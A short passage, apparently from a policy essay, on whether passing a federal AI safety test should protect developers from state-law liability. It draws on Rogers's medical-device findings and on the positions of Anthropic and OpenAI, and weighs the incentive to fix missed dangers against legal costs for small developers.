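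The law also has to settle whether passing the test protects a developer from lawsuits. Rogers's results for medical devices suggest that firms take less care when official clearance gives them that protection. Anthropic's framework says that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law, and OpenAI's blueprint opposes blanket protection. Without such protection, developers would still have a reason to fix dangers that the public test missed. But they would also still need lawyers and perhaps insurance, which small developers would have to pay for themselves.
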